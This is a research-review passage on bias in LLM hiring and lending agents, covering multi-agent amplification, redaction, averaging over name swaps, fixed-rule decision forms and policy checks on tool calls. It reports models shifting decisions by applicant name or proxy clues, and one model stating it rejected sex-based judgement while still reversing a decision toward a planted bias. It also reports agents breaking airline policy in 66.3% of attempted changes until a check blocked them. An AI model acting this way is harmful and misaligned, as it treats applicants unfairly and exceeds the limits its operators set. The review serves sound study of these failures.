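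When the models read only the evaluative sentence, flip rates rose, but the advantage that some groups had with the résumés almost disappeared. An audit of group averages would therefore have shown an improvement, even though changing the name now changed more individual decisions. With the full summary, the flip rate was close to the rate with the résumés, lower for one judge and higher for the other. Including the facts seems to prevent most of the increase in flips, and a pipeline that passes on only an assessment or a score loses that protection.

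In between 72% and 88% of the cases where a name strongly changed the wording, the wording also changed strongly between two runs with the same name. Names mostly affected assessments that were already unstable. An employer could therefore summarise each résumé twice and send it to a person if the two summaries differ greatly, without needing to know anyone's race or sex.

### Several agents influencing one another

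Adding steps doesn't always add bias. Morla and colleagues found no increase in bias when they made their prompts more elaborate, although each test was still a single model call. In studies of several models working together, exchanging answers has sometimes increased bias and sometimes suppressed it.

Madigan, Kamalaruban and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Bias and Fairness in Multi-Agent Decision Systems*, assembled 20 groups of three models. Each group predicted whether a person earned more than $50,000 or would default on a loan. The models read one another's answers and reasons and replied for up to five rounds, usually until they all agreed. Three of the groups that predicted income show how much the results varied, measured by the difference in accuracy between men and women.

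| Models in the group | Each model alone | The group, in two forms of discussion |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Mistral Nemo | 0.109, 0.108, 0.115 | 0.133, 0.136 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-4.1 mini, GPT-4.1 | 0.095, 0.108, 0.109 | 0.092, 0.077 |
| GPT-4.1, Grok 4, Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.109, 0.158, 0.080 | 0.080, 0.099 |

GPT-4.1 belonged to all three groups. Its group with Gemini 2.5 Pro and Mistral Nemo was more biased than any of its members, but its group with Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4.1 mini was less biased than any of them. Across all the groups, this measure fell by a median of 3% for income and 8% for credit. In the worst 5% of comparisons, bias rose by more than 38% for income and 45% for credit. On some other measures, the largest increases were about tenfold.

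The tenfold figure is less alarming than it sounds, since a tiny initial gap can grow tenfold and still be small. The income test also had only 488 profiles, so a two-point change in the gap could come from about five people. The study gives good evidence that testing each model separately won't predict a group's bias, but weaker evidence that discussion usually makes bias worse.

How the agents are connected also matters. In *Corrupting Ties*, Chataigner, Arzaghi and colleagues (2026) planted a bias in networks of five agents that all ran the same model. The agents had to predict income, reoffending or readmission to hospital. The researchers replaced one or more agents' answers with "true" for every man and "false" for every woman, added an openly sexist justification, and watched what the other agents did.

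In a chain, where each agent reads only the previous agent's answer, one planted answer changed the equal opportunity gap by up to 70 percentage points when the agents ran Qwen3-8B, a small model. In a network where all five agents read one another's answers and then voted, the largest change was 25 points and required four planted answers. When a central agent exchanged answers with four others, biasing the central agent changed about 27% of the others' decisions, but biasing up to three of the outer agents had almost no effect on the final decision.

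A hiring agent that searches, summarises and scores works as a chain, so a mistake at one step may go uncorrected. In Chataigner and colleagues' chains of agents, answers planted closer to the final decision generally had more influence, which is a reason to check the last steps especially carefully. However, those agents all did the same task, while each step in a real pipeline does a different one. If an early search leaves out a candidate, later steps can't correct that the way they could correct an early opinion.

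Not every model adopted the planted bias. Gemma 4 26B tended to move away from it in chains. Gemma 4 12B changed up to 20% of its final decisions in one chain, but the changes offset one another, so the equal opportunity gap barely moved. In some explanations, Qwen3-8B explicitly rejected judging people by sex but still reversed a correct decision in the direction of the bias, for example by deciding that a woman's education was no longer enough evidence of a high income.

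The bias in that experiment was blatant. In *Examining Agents' Bias Amplification versus Suppression in Multi-Agent Systems*, Wu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) planted a subtler one by telling agents to favour one sex in borderline cases without revealing it. The agents predicted whether students would pass a course. One agent explained patterns in the data, while another agent and a conventional statistical model each made a prediction. If the two predictions disagreed, a third agent acted as judge.

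The researchers measured the shift in predictions by adding the fall in the favoured group's predicted failure rate to the rise in the other group's. With Gemini 3, instructing the agents one at a time to favour women produced shifts of 7.7, 10.3 and 0.8 percentage points in mathematics results, or 18.8 in total. Instructing all three at once produced a shift of 36.6 points, almost twice as much. The results for other models don't support the paper's claim that this amplification is a general pattern. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, the separate shifts add up to 18.4 points, but the combined shift was only 9.0. DeepSeek-V3.2 and Qwen3.6+ also shifted less than the sum. GPT-5.4 shifted more than the sum, but its combined shift was only 10.3 points.

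The statistical model effectively limited bias when only one agent was biased. It reduced the effect of a biased prediction agent by 74% on average, compared with a simpler system that had neither the model nor the judge. When every language-model agent had the same instruction, more cases went to the judge, which was biased too and so failed as a check on the other agents.

### Agents on both sides of hiring

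Candidates can also use agents, which deal directly with the employer's agent. In *When Hiring Becomes Agent-Mediated*, Gao and Jiang (2026) compared two ways of screening 600 constructed pairs of résumés and jobs, using GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. In the conventional version, one model read both the résumé and the job posting and scored the match in a single call. In the other, the employer's agent read only the job posting and asked questions, and the candidate's agent answered from the résumé. Fixed rules turned the agents' changing scores into a decision.

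The conversation raised the share of applications that advanced from 33.3% to 39.3% with GPT-5.5, and from 34.0% to 35.5% with Opus 4.7. In one full run, GPT-5.5 advanced 42 additional borderline candidates but also rejected six strong ones who had passed the single call. Even after Gao and Jiang adjusted the single call's cutoff so that both methods advanced similar numbers, the methods consistently differed in whom they chose. With GPT-5.5, 43 borderline applications passed all three runs of the single call and 36 passed all three runs of the conversation, but only 24 were on both lists.

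Some of the additional successes also depended on luck. When the researchers ran GPT-5.5's conversations three more times, all 24 applications on both lists passed every time, but only 7 of the 12 that had consistently passed through conversation alone did so again.

These results show that an employer can't apply a bias audit of the single call to the conversation, even if the model and the number of people who advance stay the same. They don't show that two-sided hiring enlarges group disparities, because Gao and Jiang did no demographic analysis. The conversation itself may not have caused the differences in results, since the methods also differed in their rules and number of model calls. Every candidate in the test had the same kind of agent. If some applicants had better ones, the quality of an applicant's software could become another irrelevant feature that affects who gets an interview.

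### When past decisions become evidence

An employer usually learns how well people perform only by hiring them. Suppose an agent hires one person from group B, the person does badly, and the agent avoids the group from then on. Its record for group B stays at no successes out of one because the agent makes no later hires that could correct it. Even if 90% of people in every group would succeed, one agent in ten would start with a failure like this.

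Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Develop Novel Social Biases Through Adaptive Exploration*, tested such feedback with a game. A model filled 40 jobs in a fictional town, each time choosing among four applicants, one from each of four invented groups. After each choice it was told whether the hire had succeeded. It was not told that every applicant had a 90% chance of success in every job.

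The researchers measured how strongly the model sorted groups into four types of work (for example, doctors, lawyers, childcare aides and janitors). Their index is 0 if every group is spread evenly across the types and 2 if each group does only one type of work. Random hiring scored 0.25, because chance leaves some imbalance in 40 decisions. Human players scored 0.84, and the leading models of the time averaged 1.39. OpenAI's o3 reached 1.83.

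The groups that ended up in each type of work varied from game to game, which suggests that the models were generalising from early successes rather than repeating stereotypes from their training data. Newer and larger models sorted people more strongly than their predecessors, although they tend to do better on standard bias tests with single questions. Every choice in this game is equally likely to succeed, so an agent that repeats whatever worked before does no worse, and an employer that looked only at how its hires performed would see nothing wrong.

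More information about applicants, such as age and education, generally reduced the sorting in a similar game about placing refugees. Telling the models to be fair worked only some of the time. The most effective change was a bonus for variety, which shrank each time the model hired from the same group for the same type of work. It reduced sorting below the level of random hiring for almost every model, with Gemini the main exception. But the groups in the hiring game were identical. The researchers note that such a bonus can lower the number of successful hires if the groups' success rates differ, for instance because of education.

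Feedback can also pass through people. The review *Generative AI Use in Entrepreneurship* (2026) describes an experiment by Glickman and Sharot in which an image generator asked for "a financial manager" mostly produced images of white men. Participants who saw the images became more likely to pick white men as financial managers. The experiment did not test a deployed hiring system, but if recruiters' judgements shift in the same way, an agent that learns from their shortlists would store the shift as a preference and use it in the next search.

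## Can a single decision be made insensitive to irrelevant features?

A bias that grows over several steps has to enter at one of them, so it makes sense to protect each decision separately. An employer can hide an irrelevant feature from the model, average out its effect, or let a fixed rule make the decision. Hiding works for details that software can delete, such as a name. Averaging also works for features that are always present in some form, such as the order of a list. A fixed rule gives the strongest protection, because only the facts the employer has chosen to count can affect it.

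### Hiding the feature

Redaction removes a detail from a file before the model reads it. If two applications differ only in the applicant's name, deleting the name makes them identical, so the model has no basis for treating them differently.

OpenAI's open-source Privacy Filter caught every name in the Japanese résumés that Hoffstedde and colleagues tested, and redaction removed nearly all of the gender effect. Even at the setting that makes a model's answers most repeatable, 17% of pairs of identical prompts still got different scores, but this random variation did not depend on the candidates' names.

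Redaction has to come before any model handles the file, even one that only tidies or summarises it. Leininger, Veit and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness Beyond Anonymization?*, had language models write German résumés from 30 anonymous profiles, each paired with 40 different names. They then deleted the names and contact details and neutralised gendered job titles. A simple classifier using only word frequencies still correctly identified whether the original name was male or female for 82.5% of GPT-4o-mini's résumés and 87.7% of Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite's, compared with 50% for guessing.

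The classifier's main clue to gender was *Fachkraft*, a gender-neutral German word for a specialist, which the models used more often for women. For men, GPT-4o-mini tended to use the gendered equivalent and Gemini tended to use *Profi*. The classifier could hardly distinguish German names from Turkish ones. The study didn't test whether such differences would affect a hiring model's decisions, but an employer can avoid the problem in its own pipeline by deleting the name first.

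### Clues that survive redaction

Deleting a name from a file leaves other clues to a person's ethnicity and sex, and language models are good at picking them up. In *Small Changes, Big Impact*, Tan, Khoo and colleagues (2026) took 100 résumés without names, written for real job adverts in Singapore, and added languages, activities, volunteering and hobbies associated with men or women from four ethnic groups. Models then identified the intended ethnicity and sex with F1 scores (a measure of accuracy with a maximum of 1) above 0.9.

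Gemini 3 Flash could infer ethnicity from languages alone, scoring about 0.97 when languages were the only clue in the résumé and 0.13 when there were no clues. To infer sex, it needed several weak clues together. It scored 0.47 with languages alone, and its score rose to 0.77 when the researchers added activities, then 0.86 with volunteering and 0.98 with hobbies. A robotics club, home-built computers and an interest in martial arts don't individually prove that someone is a man, but together they make a confident guess possible.

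An employer could also delete the languages. In *Beyond the Name*, Chen and Xiao (2026) tested whether this would be enough by writing 620 résumés for jobs in Sydney that all listed English as the only language. The résumés differed only in a passage about community work and interests, which hinted at an Anglo, First Nations, Chinese, Indian or Vietnamese background. Models with public weights identified the intended group 76% of the time. They were always right when the clues were explicit, but with the faintest clues, accuracy ranged from 9% to 69% across models. Software can delete a language field by rule, but it would have to cut whole passages to remove clues like these.

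A model that can infer someone's background may not act on it, and the two studies disagree about whether models do. Tan and colleagues found that 18 models ranked groups of candidates in a fairly consistent order, with Chinese and Caucasian candidates near the top and Indian and Malay candidates near the bottom. The best and worst groups differed by an average of 6 or 7 percentage points, both in how often candidates beat a version without the clues to their background and in how often they reached the top score for a job. Chen and Xiao found that background changed suitability scores by less than 0.13 points out of 100, and most of their models shortlisted everyone.

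The clues may explain part of the disagreement, since only the Singapore résumés listed different languages. The measures also differ. If a model scores in whole points, an average difference of 0.13 could mean that 13 in 100 candidates lose one point. Losing that point matters if the employer interviews only candidates who tie for first place. Chen and Xiao also counted top scores, but their results were too noisy to settle the question.

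Wording can also be a proxy for gender. *Before a Human Reads the Name* (Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues, 2026) tested five models on 2,484 résumés with male or female cues, asking for salary estimates. Every model's average estimate was 1.0% to 2.8% higher for the male version, whether the model played an ordinary recruiter or a senior one. A second experiment, with 300 résumés and four models, separated the effect of the header (name, title and pronouns) from that of descriptions such as "decisive" for men and "empathetic" for women. The male descriptions raised the estimate in all eight tests, and the male header did so in four. Where the header had a detectable effect, it accounted for roughly a third to three fifths of the gap, so redacting it would have left the rest.

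Some of that remainder may be legitimate. The descriptions included phrases like "technical lead" for men and "people manager" for women, and an employer might reasonably pay these roles differently. To separate legitimate differences from bias, Yu, Park and Moon (2026), in *PopResume*, split the effect of a protected characteristic into a part that runs through job-relevant qualifications and a part that runs through proxies. They audited eight models this way and found patterns of discrimination that did not show in the overall gap between groups.

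Heavier redaction can therefore remove relevant information. Membership in a robotics club suggests the applicant's sex, but it may also be evidence of technical interest. The software also has to delete the same sections for everyone. When Chen and Xiao forced models to choose between a résumé with the passage on community work and the same résumé without it, the models chose the fuller one about 60% of the time, so a filter that cut the passage only when it revealed a minority background could put those applicants at a disadvantage. Masking also doesn't guarantee equal results. A Danish platform that hides people's identities still shows a disparity.

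### Averaging over swaps

Suppose the model gives a file 70 points under one name and 64 under another. The software can run both versions and use the average, 67, whichever name the applicant has. If f(x, z) is the model's score for a file x with feature z, and z₁ to zₖ are the versions on a fixed list, the final score is

g(x) = [f(x, z₁) + f(x, z₂) + … + f(x, zₖ)] / k

The applicant's own name doesn't appear on the right-hand side, so it can't affect the result. This is true however the model works and whichever group it favours, so a reversal like the one in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* would make no difference.

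The list of names has to be the same for every applicant. If the software averaged an applicant's own name with five standard ones, that name would still carry a sixth of the weight, and a six-point effect would only shrink to one point. Averaging over a fixed list is in effect redaction with real names as placeholders. That could help with a model like GPT-4o, which refused many files in which a marker replaced the name.

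The guarantee covers the listed swaps and nothing else. Suppose the model also scores candidates differently depending on a club they mention.

| Club on the résumé | Score with name A | Score with name B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess club | 70 | 64 | 67 |
| Women's chess club | 66 | 60 | 63 |

The name no longer affects the candidate's score, but the second club still lowers it by four points. The employer could add the clubs to the list of swaps, but only after somebody has thought of them. Some combinations would also make little sense, such as a man's name with a women's club, and the mismatch might affect the model's score.

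*Test-Time Fairness and Robustness in Large Language Models* (2024) distinguishes two standards. The weaker one requires the overall distribution of predictions to stay the same when the feature changes, while the stronger one requires each individual's prediction to stay the same. If one candidate scores 70 with name A and 64 with name B, and another scores the reverse, the distribution is identical under both names, but each candidate's score depends on the name. Averaging each candidate's scores under the two names meets the stronger standard for a swap of text, but it can't show what an applicant's file would have looked like if they had grown up in a different group, with different schools, clubs and jobs.

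The main drawback is the number of model calls. Six names mean six calls per applicant, or 60,000 calls for 10,000 applicants. Varying more features multiplies the number of calls, since six names, three ages and five home addresses make 90 versions of each file. The software can try a random selection of these versions, but then two applicants with otherwise identical files may get slightly different scores by chance. Repeated calls do reduce noise, though. If chance typically moves one score by 3 points, it moves the average of six independent scores by only 3/√6 ≈ 1.2 points.

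Averaging treats people equally, but it doesn't give everyone their better score. The candidate who scored 70 and 64 averages 67, so with a cutoff of 65 they would get an interview under either name. With a cutoff of 68, they would be rejected under either name, even though the model alone would have accepted the version that scored 70.

### The order of the candidates

Software can't redact the order of a list, because a list always has one. The simplest remedy is to shuffle the list. Early applicants then have no better chance of a favoured position than late ones, but whoever draws a bad position is still at a disadvantage. Averaging the results over every possible order removes the effect of position altogether, but the number of orders grows quickly. Three candidates have 6 possible orders, five have 120, and ten have more than 3.6 million.

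Some versions need fewer model calls. With ten candidates, the software can rotate the list so that everyone occupies each position once, which takes 10 calls, although most candidates keep the same neighbours. It can also compare every pair in both orders, which takes 90. If each position keeps its label, so that the first is always "A", rotation also gives every candidate each label. It therefore evens out preferences for positions and for labels, and the employer doesn't need to know which the model has.

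If a model always picks the first of two résumés, averaging its choices over both orders produces a tie, not a judgement about which is better. The models in *Beyond the Name* behaved much like this when Chen and Xiao made them choose between nearly identical résumés. When ties were allowed, seven of nine models declared one in at least 94% of comparisons. The forced choices had also produced an apparent selection ratio of 0.39 between groups, far below the four-fifths threshold, but this disparity disappeared when ties were allowed. An employer that insists on a winner may therefore create a disparity that allowing ties would avoid.

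The other candidates on the list can also influence a choice, whatever their order. In *Irrelevant Alternatives Bias Large Language Model Hiring Decisions*, Valkanova and Yordanov (2024) asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to hire a nurse for a job in which clinical decisions and patient care were equally important. Candidate A had 3 years' experience in clinical decisions and 6 in patient care, while candidate B had 6 and 3. The researchers then added candidate C, who had 2 and 5. C is worse than A in both respects, so adding C shouldn't affect the choice between A and B.

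In eleven of the twelve combinations of two models and six occupations, adding a weaker candidate made the model more likely to choose the one the weaker candidate resembled, even though the researchers averaged the choices over all six orders. Warning the models about the effect didn't remove it. Both models are old, and newer ones may behave differently, but averaging over orders doesn't protect against this kind of influence.

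Scoring each candidate in a separate call solves both problems, because the model never sees the other candidates. Chen and Xiao (2026), in *Competence-Preserving Resume Perturbations Expose Presentation Sensitivity in LLM Screening*, used this method to test whether a résumé's presentation matters. They invented 102 candidates for 17 occupations and wrote each résumé in five ways: as bullet points, with extra words, in paragraphs, in AI-polished prose, and with the kind of errors software makes when extracting text from a file. Then they compared the scores of candidates for the same job.

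Changing the presentation changed the result in 29% to 46% of comparisons, depending on the model. A fifth of the pairs were equally qualified, and a move from a tie to a narrow lead counted as a change, but that can't account for all the changes. The models were small and old, with at most 8 billion parameters. Llama 3.1 8B, which was best at recognising the stronger candidate, still changed its result in 30% of comparisons. An employer could average over several rewordings of a résumé, but couldn't cover every possible wording.

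There is also no complete list of irrelevant claims that might sway a model. In *Is Your LLM-as-a-Recommender Agent Trustable?*, Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built hiring tests in which the best candidate met three criteria and the others met two. They then gave a weaker candidate a chief executive's recommendation, a competing offer from Google or a prestigious background. Such additions often swayed models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4o, in hiring, shopping and paper review, even though the models could find the best option. A past job at a leading company may be relevant, but a competing offer is little evidence of whether someone meets the criteria.

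### Letting a fixed rule decide

Structured decomposition requires a list of features that should affect the decision, whereas redaction and averaging require a list of features to exclude. The model reads the file and fills in a short form, and an ordinary program applies a fixed rule to the form. If the form has no field for a competing offer, the offer can affect the decision only by changing how the model fills in the other fields.

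*When Names Change Verdicts* (Basu and Chakraborty, 2026) tested this design with a method called ICE-GUARD. It used 3,000 short cases in ten domains, each with two versions that differed in one of three ways. A demographic swap changed "James Smith" to "Jamal Washington", for example. An authority swap attributed a study to a community college instead of Harvard Medical School. A framing swap changed "95% of patients survived" to "5% of patients died".

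First, 11 models decided directly. Each model judged both versions of about 300 of the cases, and the table shows how often the decision changed.

| Domain | Demographic | Authority | Framing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finance | 4.7% | 22.6% | 20.4% |
| Hiring | 2.7% | 10.9% | 4.5% |
| Content moderation | 4.7% | 6.5% | 6.6% |
| Insurance | 4.5% | 5.5% | 5.6% |
| Healthcare | 0.9% | 3.8% | 3.8% |
| Lending | 0.0% | 3.6% | 3.7% |
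| Criminal justice | 3.7% | 2.8% | 1.8% |
| Legal | 0.9% | 0.9% | 2.8% |
| Education | 0.0% | 0.9% | 0.0% |
| Customer service | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.9% |
| Mean | 2.2% | 5.8% | 5.0% |

Basu and Chakraborty conclude that authority and framing matter more than demographics. However, about 5% of decisions also changed when they altered only punctuation or replaced a word with a synonym. The average for authority is barely above that baseline, and the average for framing is about the same as it. Without finance, the two averages fall to 3.9% and 3.3%. Only authority and framing in finance, and authority in hiring, are clearly above the baseline. The baseline is also crude, since three models changed only 1.1% to 1.3% of their decisions and so can't have had 5% noise.

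Real cases may produce more flips than invented ones. On 300 cases based on the COMPAS data about criminal defendants, GPT-5.2 changed its decision in 7.5% of demographic swaps, 14% of authority swaps and 16% of framing swaps. All three rates are higher than those for the invented criminal cases, although the rates for invented cases are averages over 11 models.

In a finance example of the fixed rule, a company called Silverline Analytics has revenue of $285 million, growth of 28% and a price-to-earnings ratio of 42. The recommendation to buy its shares comes from JP Morgan's top-rated analyst for the sector in one version and from a retail investor's blog in the other. A model that decides directly outputs "buy" in the first version and "hold" in the second. When the model only fills in the form, it records "strong" fundamentals and a "high" price-to-earnings ratio in both versions, so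 the rule returns "buy" each time.

The example also shows why the finance figures are hard to interpret. An investor might have good reason to trust a top-rated analyst more than an unknown blogger, so some of the 22.6% may reflect sensible judgement, which the fixed rule removes along with the bias.

The researchers tested the design on nine of the models.

| Model | Flip rate when the model decides | Flip rate with a fixed rule | Change |
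|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi-K2.5 | 5.5% | 0.0% | −100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 5.3% | 0.2% | −96% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 6.0% | 1.7% | −72% |
| Qwen3-32B | 7.7% | 2.5% | −68% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 5.3% | 2.7% | −49% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 4.0% | 2.4% | −40% |
| Mistral Small 24B | 5.7% | 4.1% | −28% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1.3% | 1.3% | 0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 3.7% | 6.2% | +68% |

The median reduction in bias was 49%. Claude Opus 4.6 did not improve, but it had little bias to remove. GPT-5.2 got worse, and Basu and Chakraborty say this was probably because it filled in the forms inconsistently. The changes for GPT-5.2, Mistral Small and Gemini 3 Flash could also be due to chance, since the comparison uses only 300 direct decisions per model.

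The two best results came from Kimi-K2.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which completed only about a third of the 1,500 cases planned for the fixed rule. They may have completed no cases in education, one of the hardest domains for this design, which would have made their test easier. The confidence intervals for education fit a sample of 270 cases per type of swap, which is what the other seven models would have supplied by themselves. Without these two models, the median reduction would be 40%.

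In hiring, no decision changed under any type of swap with the fixed rule, whereas authority swaps had changed 10.9% of the models' direct decisions. In education, flip rates with the fixed rule were 16.3% for framing and 12.2% for authority. Basu and Chakraborty describe this as residual bias, but the rates were 0.0% and 0.9% when the models decided directly, so the design seems to have created the problem in that domain.

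### How bias gets through the form

The model still fills in the form, and an irrelevant feature can affect what it writes and therefore the decision. ICE-GUARD's rule for loans, for example, gives 2 points for good credit, 1 for stable employment and 1 for low debt relative to income, and approves anyone with at least 2 points.

Suppose an applicant has fair credit, low debt and three jobs in five years. If the file describes the applicant as having "moved up twice", the model may record stable employment, and the rule approves the loan with 2 points. If the description is "left two jobs", the model may record unstable employment, and the rule refuses the loan with 1 point. This change in wording would make no difference for an applicant with good credit, which is enough for approval by itself.

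Some fields therefore need more careful checking than others. Employment and debt can each be favourable or unfavourable, which makes four combinations. Changing the credit rating from good to fair reverses the decision in three of them. Changing the employment field affects the decision only when credit is less than good and debt is low. An employer can identify the most influential fields from the rule before it processes any applications.

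Fields that ask for a judgement let in more bias than fields that ask for a fact. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, five decisions out of 300 still changed, which the researchers traced to framing that got through in the fields for a company's "fundamentals" and for context. Rewriting the extraction instructions reduced the number to four. The paper's figure of a 78% total reduction is correct, but almost all of it came from the fixed rule.

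The résumé summaries in *Bias in the Tails* fit this pattern. Changing the name affected the summaries' judgements more than their facts, and it shifted the mix of tasks in the factual sentences by less than 2 percentage points. A form for a hiring agent should therefore ask for the number of years in each role, not for "strong experience". The difference between facts and judgements can't be the whole explanation, though, because ICE-GUARD's hiring form included a field for fit with the role and still produced no flips.

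Limiting the information given to the second step of a decision also helps. Germany's central bank uses language models to check whether securities meet its criteria, and *LLM-Based Examination of Eligibility Criteria from Securities Prospectuses* (2026) describes a system that first extracts passages from the legal documents and then interprets only those passages. A model given everything at once might judge a security using prior information about the issuer. According to the paper, this separation removes some but not all sources of bias.

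A stricter version requires proof for each entry. Hölter, Geis and colleagues (2026), in *A decision-basis contract for auditable LLM-assisted medical billing verification*, had models check whether a doctor's notes supported each item on a bill. The model had to quote the notes to say that they supported or contradicted an item, and the software checked that the quotation appeared in them word for word. The system couldn't approve an item without a valid quotation. Fixed rules checked quantities and forbidden combinations.

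The researchers compared this with letting the model decide everything, using 36 invented cases and four models. Across the 144 results, the stricter system was right 111 times and the models alone 118 times. But the stricter system wrongly approved only 6 bills, while the models alone wrongly approved 16, and most of that improvement came from one model. The stricter system made some of its errors by discarding correct judgements because the quotation was missing or inexact. The study didn't test for bias. Requiring a quotation would stop a model from inventing a gap in someone's career, but the model could still quote a real gap for one applicant and overlook the same gap for another.

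The designs also work together. If software deletes the names before the model fills in the form, the names can't influence any of the entries. As with summaries, filling in the form twice would show which entries are unreliable.

### When the rule is the problem

A fixed rule can itself disadvantage a group. Suppose a rule requires five years of continuous employment, and 60% of group A but only 45% of group B meet that condition, because more people in group B have taken time off to care for children. The selection ratio is 0.75, below the four-fifths threshold, even though the flip rate for names is zero. The rule also makes the disparity more consistent, because it applies the same condition every time.

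Even if a written rule is biased, an employer can read it and change it. The employer can see the word "continuous" and ask whether the job requires it. If the forms record employment dates, the employer can apply a new rule based on total years to every past application within seconds, without calling the model again. If 64% of group A and 56% of group B would then qualify, the ratio between the groups' rates rises to 0.88. If a language model had a similar preference, there would be no line of text to edit. *A Neuro-Symbolic Framework for Accountability in Public-Sector AI* (2025) recommends the same division of labour for public agencies, with models handling the variety of ordinary language and written rules making decisions verifiable and traceable. With written rules, a rejected applicant could also learn exactly which condition they failed to meet.

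This reply is weaker when the form leaves something out. An applicant who learned the relevant skills in the army, or ran a family business without a job title, may have no suitable box to fill. Basu and Chakraborty accept that fixed rules can't handle cases their designers didn't foresee, and they recommend the design for decisions with well-defined criteria. A model that reads the whole file might recognise the applicant's ability, but it might also be swayed by how they describe it.

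Designers can write the exceptions they do foresee into the rules. *Confidently Wrong* (2026) presents the Aethis Eligibility Module, in which language models turn official texts into formal rules and a separate program applies them. The paper tested chains of exceptions, in which one exception limits another. Language models that decided such cases directly made systematic errors, whereas the program matched the benchmark's rules every time, as it was bound to, because it executes those rules. The result shows that software can apply complicated exceptions reliably, but not that the rules contain the right exceptions.

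For everything else, the form needs an option for cases that don't fit, and the software can hold back a rejection until a person has read the file. This protects unusual applicants from a rule that wasn't written with them in mind, but it also brings back discretion. If unusual careers are more common in one group than another, members of that group will depend more on the reader's judgement.

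## Which limits on an agent's actions reduce the harm?

Some biased judgements will get past redaction, averaging and fixed rules. An organisation can limit their consequences by controlling which actions the agent may take, how many, and which need a person's approval. With these limits, the agent may still score an applicant too low, but the low score does not automatically trigger a rejection email.

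### How a policy check works

An agent acts by calling tools, which are programs that send emails, change bookings or refuse loans. A policy check is software that compares a call the agent proposes, such as rejecting an applicant, with written rules before the call runs. In *Agentao* (2026), a design for software that runs agents, the check can allow the call, deny it or ask a person.

*NOMOS* (Yu, Kim and Choi, 2026) builds checks of this kind from ordinary written policies. A language model first translates each clause of a policy into a candidate rule, and software tests the candidates for errors. Enforcing the finished rules requires no model, and each decision takes microseconds.

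One test simulated an airline's customer service, where the policy includes the sentence "Basic economy flights cannot be modified". When the agent calls the tool that changes the flights in a reservation, the software finds the rules that cover that tool and looks up the cabin class in data that earlier tool calls returned. If the cabin is basic economy, the software blocks the change and sends back an error message with the rule and the original policy sentence, so that the agent can try something else.

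A rule can be a prohibition, which blocks an action while a condition holds, or a precondition, which blocks it until a condition holds. The difference matters when information is missing. Suppose an employer forbids the agent to reject anyone who has a nursing licence. If an applicant's licence is missing from the records, the rule doesn't block the rejection. If the employer instead requires a recruiter's approval before any rejection, a missing approval does block it. Preconditions are therefore safer for applicants.

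The software accepts facts only from tool results and the user's own messages, so an agent can't unlock an action by claiming that someone approved it. Each approval also works only once. In a hiring system, however, a tool result may come from a model, and the software would still treat it as a fact. Bias can then enter through the tool result, as it does through the forms in structured decomposition.

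A check can also depend on where information came from. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor called FORGE that records which earlier messages and files may have influenced each action. FORGE can block an email to an outsider if both a sensitive file and an untrusted document may have influenced the email. An employer could adapt this to block any rejection that an unredacted application may have influenced. That would protect redaction even if the agent found the applicant's name elsewhere, such as in an old email. But the record would show only that the name was available to the agent, not that it changed the decision.

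### What the checks achieve, and what they block by mistake

In the airline test, 66.3% of the changes an undefended agent attempted broke the policy, compared with 2.6% with the check. In a similar test with a retailer, the figure fell from 30.8% to 6.9%. The 66.3% depends on a strict reading of when the agent needs a customer's confirmation, and a looser reading lowers it to 36.8%. With the check, the agent also attempted fewer changes in the airline test, 116 instead of 353. But its results over repeated tries at the same task improved, so it didn't succeed simply by doing less.

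These tests measured whether agents broke rules, not whether they were biased. They are good evidence that software can keep an agent within written limits, but how much applicants benefit depends on whether those limits cover the actions that harm them.

The rules can also be wrong. In the retail test, the policy required the agent to confirm a customer's identity before anything else. The model turned this into a rule that blocked every tool, including the two that look up a customer's identity, so no conversation could have started. Automatic tests repaired or rejected 37% of the candidate rules for the airline and 13% for the retailer because of structural faults like this one.

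Those tests can't detect a rule that works but has the wrong meaning. A telecom company's policy required the agent to check that a bill was overdue before requesting payment, but the model produced a rule against requesting payment when a bill was overdue. Yu and colleagues found the mistake by replaying old conversations in which the agent had completed its task; the rule would have blocked 47 of the 49 payment requests. An employer could look for bias in its rules the same way, by replaying last year's applications and comparing how often a rule blocks invitations to each group.

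Even a sensible rule can block legitimate actions. In simulated banking tasks, one rule allowed payments only to accounts that the user had named or had paid before. It also blocked a legitimate payment because the account number appeared only in the bill. The agent completed 79.2% of ordinary banking tasks without the rule and 70.8% with it. A rule that relies on past transactions would block new customers more often than established ones, so if one group has more new customers, the rule will create a disparity of its own.

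### A short list of permitted actions

The simplest limit is to give the agent few tools. *ActGov* (2026), a design for checking tool calls, first restricts the agent to the minimum permissions its task requires, then applies its other rules within those permissions. A hiring agent might be allowed to read applications, send a standard invitation and draft a rejection, but not to search the web or contact former employers.

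Limiting what a hiring agent can do removes some of the ways bias could affect an applicant. An agent that can't search the web can't find a candidate's photograph there. One that can send only standard invitations can't write a warmer one to candidates from a favoured group, though its choice of whom to invite could still be biased.

### How much harm builds up between checks

Suppose a lender's agent handles 4,000 applications a month from group B and wrongly refuses them at a rate 3 percentage points higher than equally qualified applications from group A. The extra refusals harm 120 people a month. By the first check for disparities, they will have harmed 360 people if the lender checks quarterly, or about 28 if it checks weekly.

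The figure of 28 assumes that the first weekly check finds the problem, which is unlikely. Say about 920 people from each group apply every week, and the agent refuses 30% of group A and 33% of group B. Chance alone often produces a gap of 2 points in a week's data, so a standard statistical test on that data would detect the bias only a little more than a quarter of the time. With a month's data, the test would detect it about 82% of the time, but by then the bias would have harmed 120 people.

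Waiting for complaints would be worse than looking for mistakes directly. According to West Hawaii Today's *New California law prohibits using AI as basis to deny health insurance* (2025), state senator Josh Becker cited figures showing that US health insurers denied more than 49 million claims in 2021 and that customers appealed less than 0.2% of them. At that rate, the lender's 120 wrongly refused applicants a month would produce about one appeal every four months. People with a good case may appeal more often than others, but most wrongful refusals will still stand unless the lender looks for them itself.

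### Authority to approve but not to refuse

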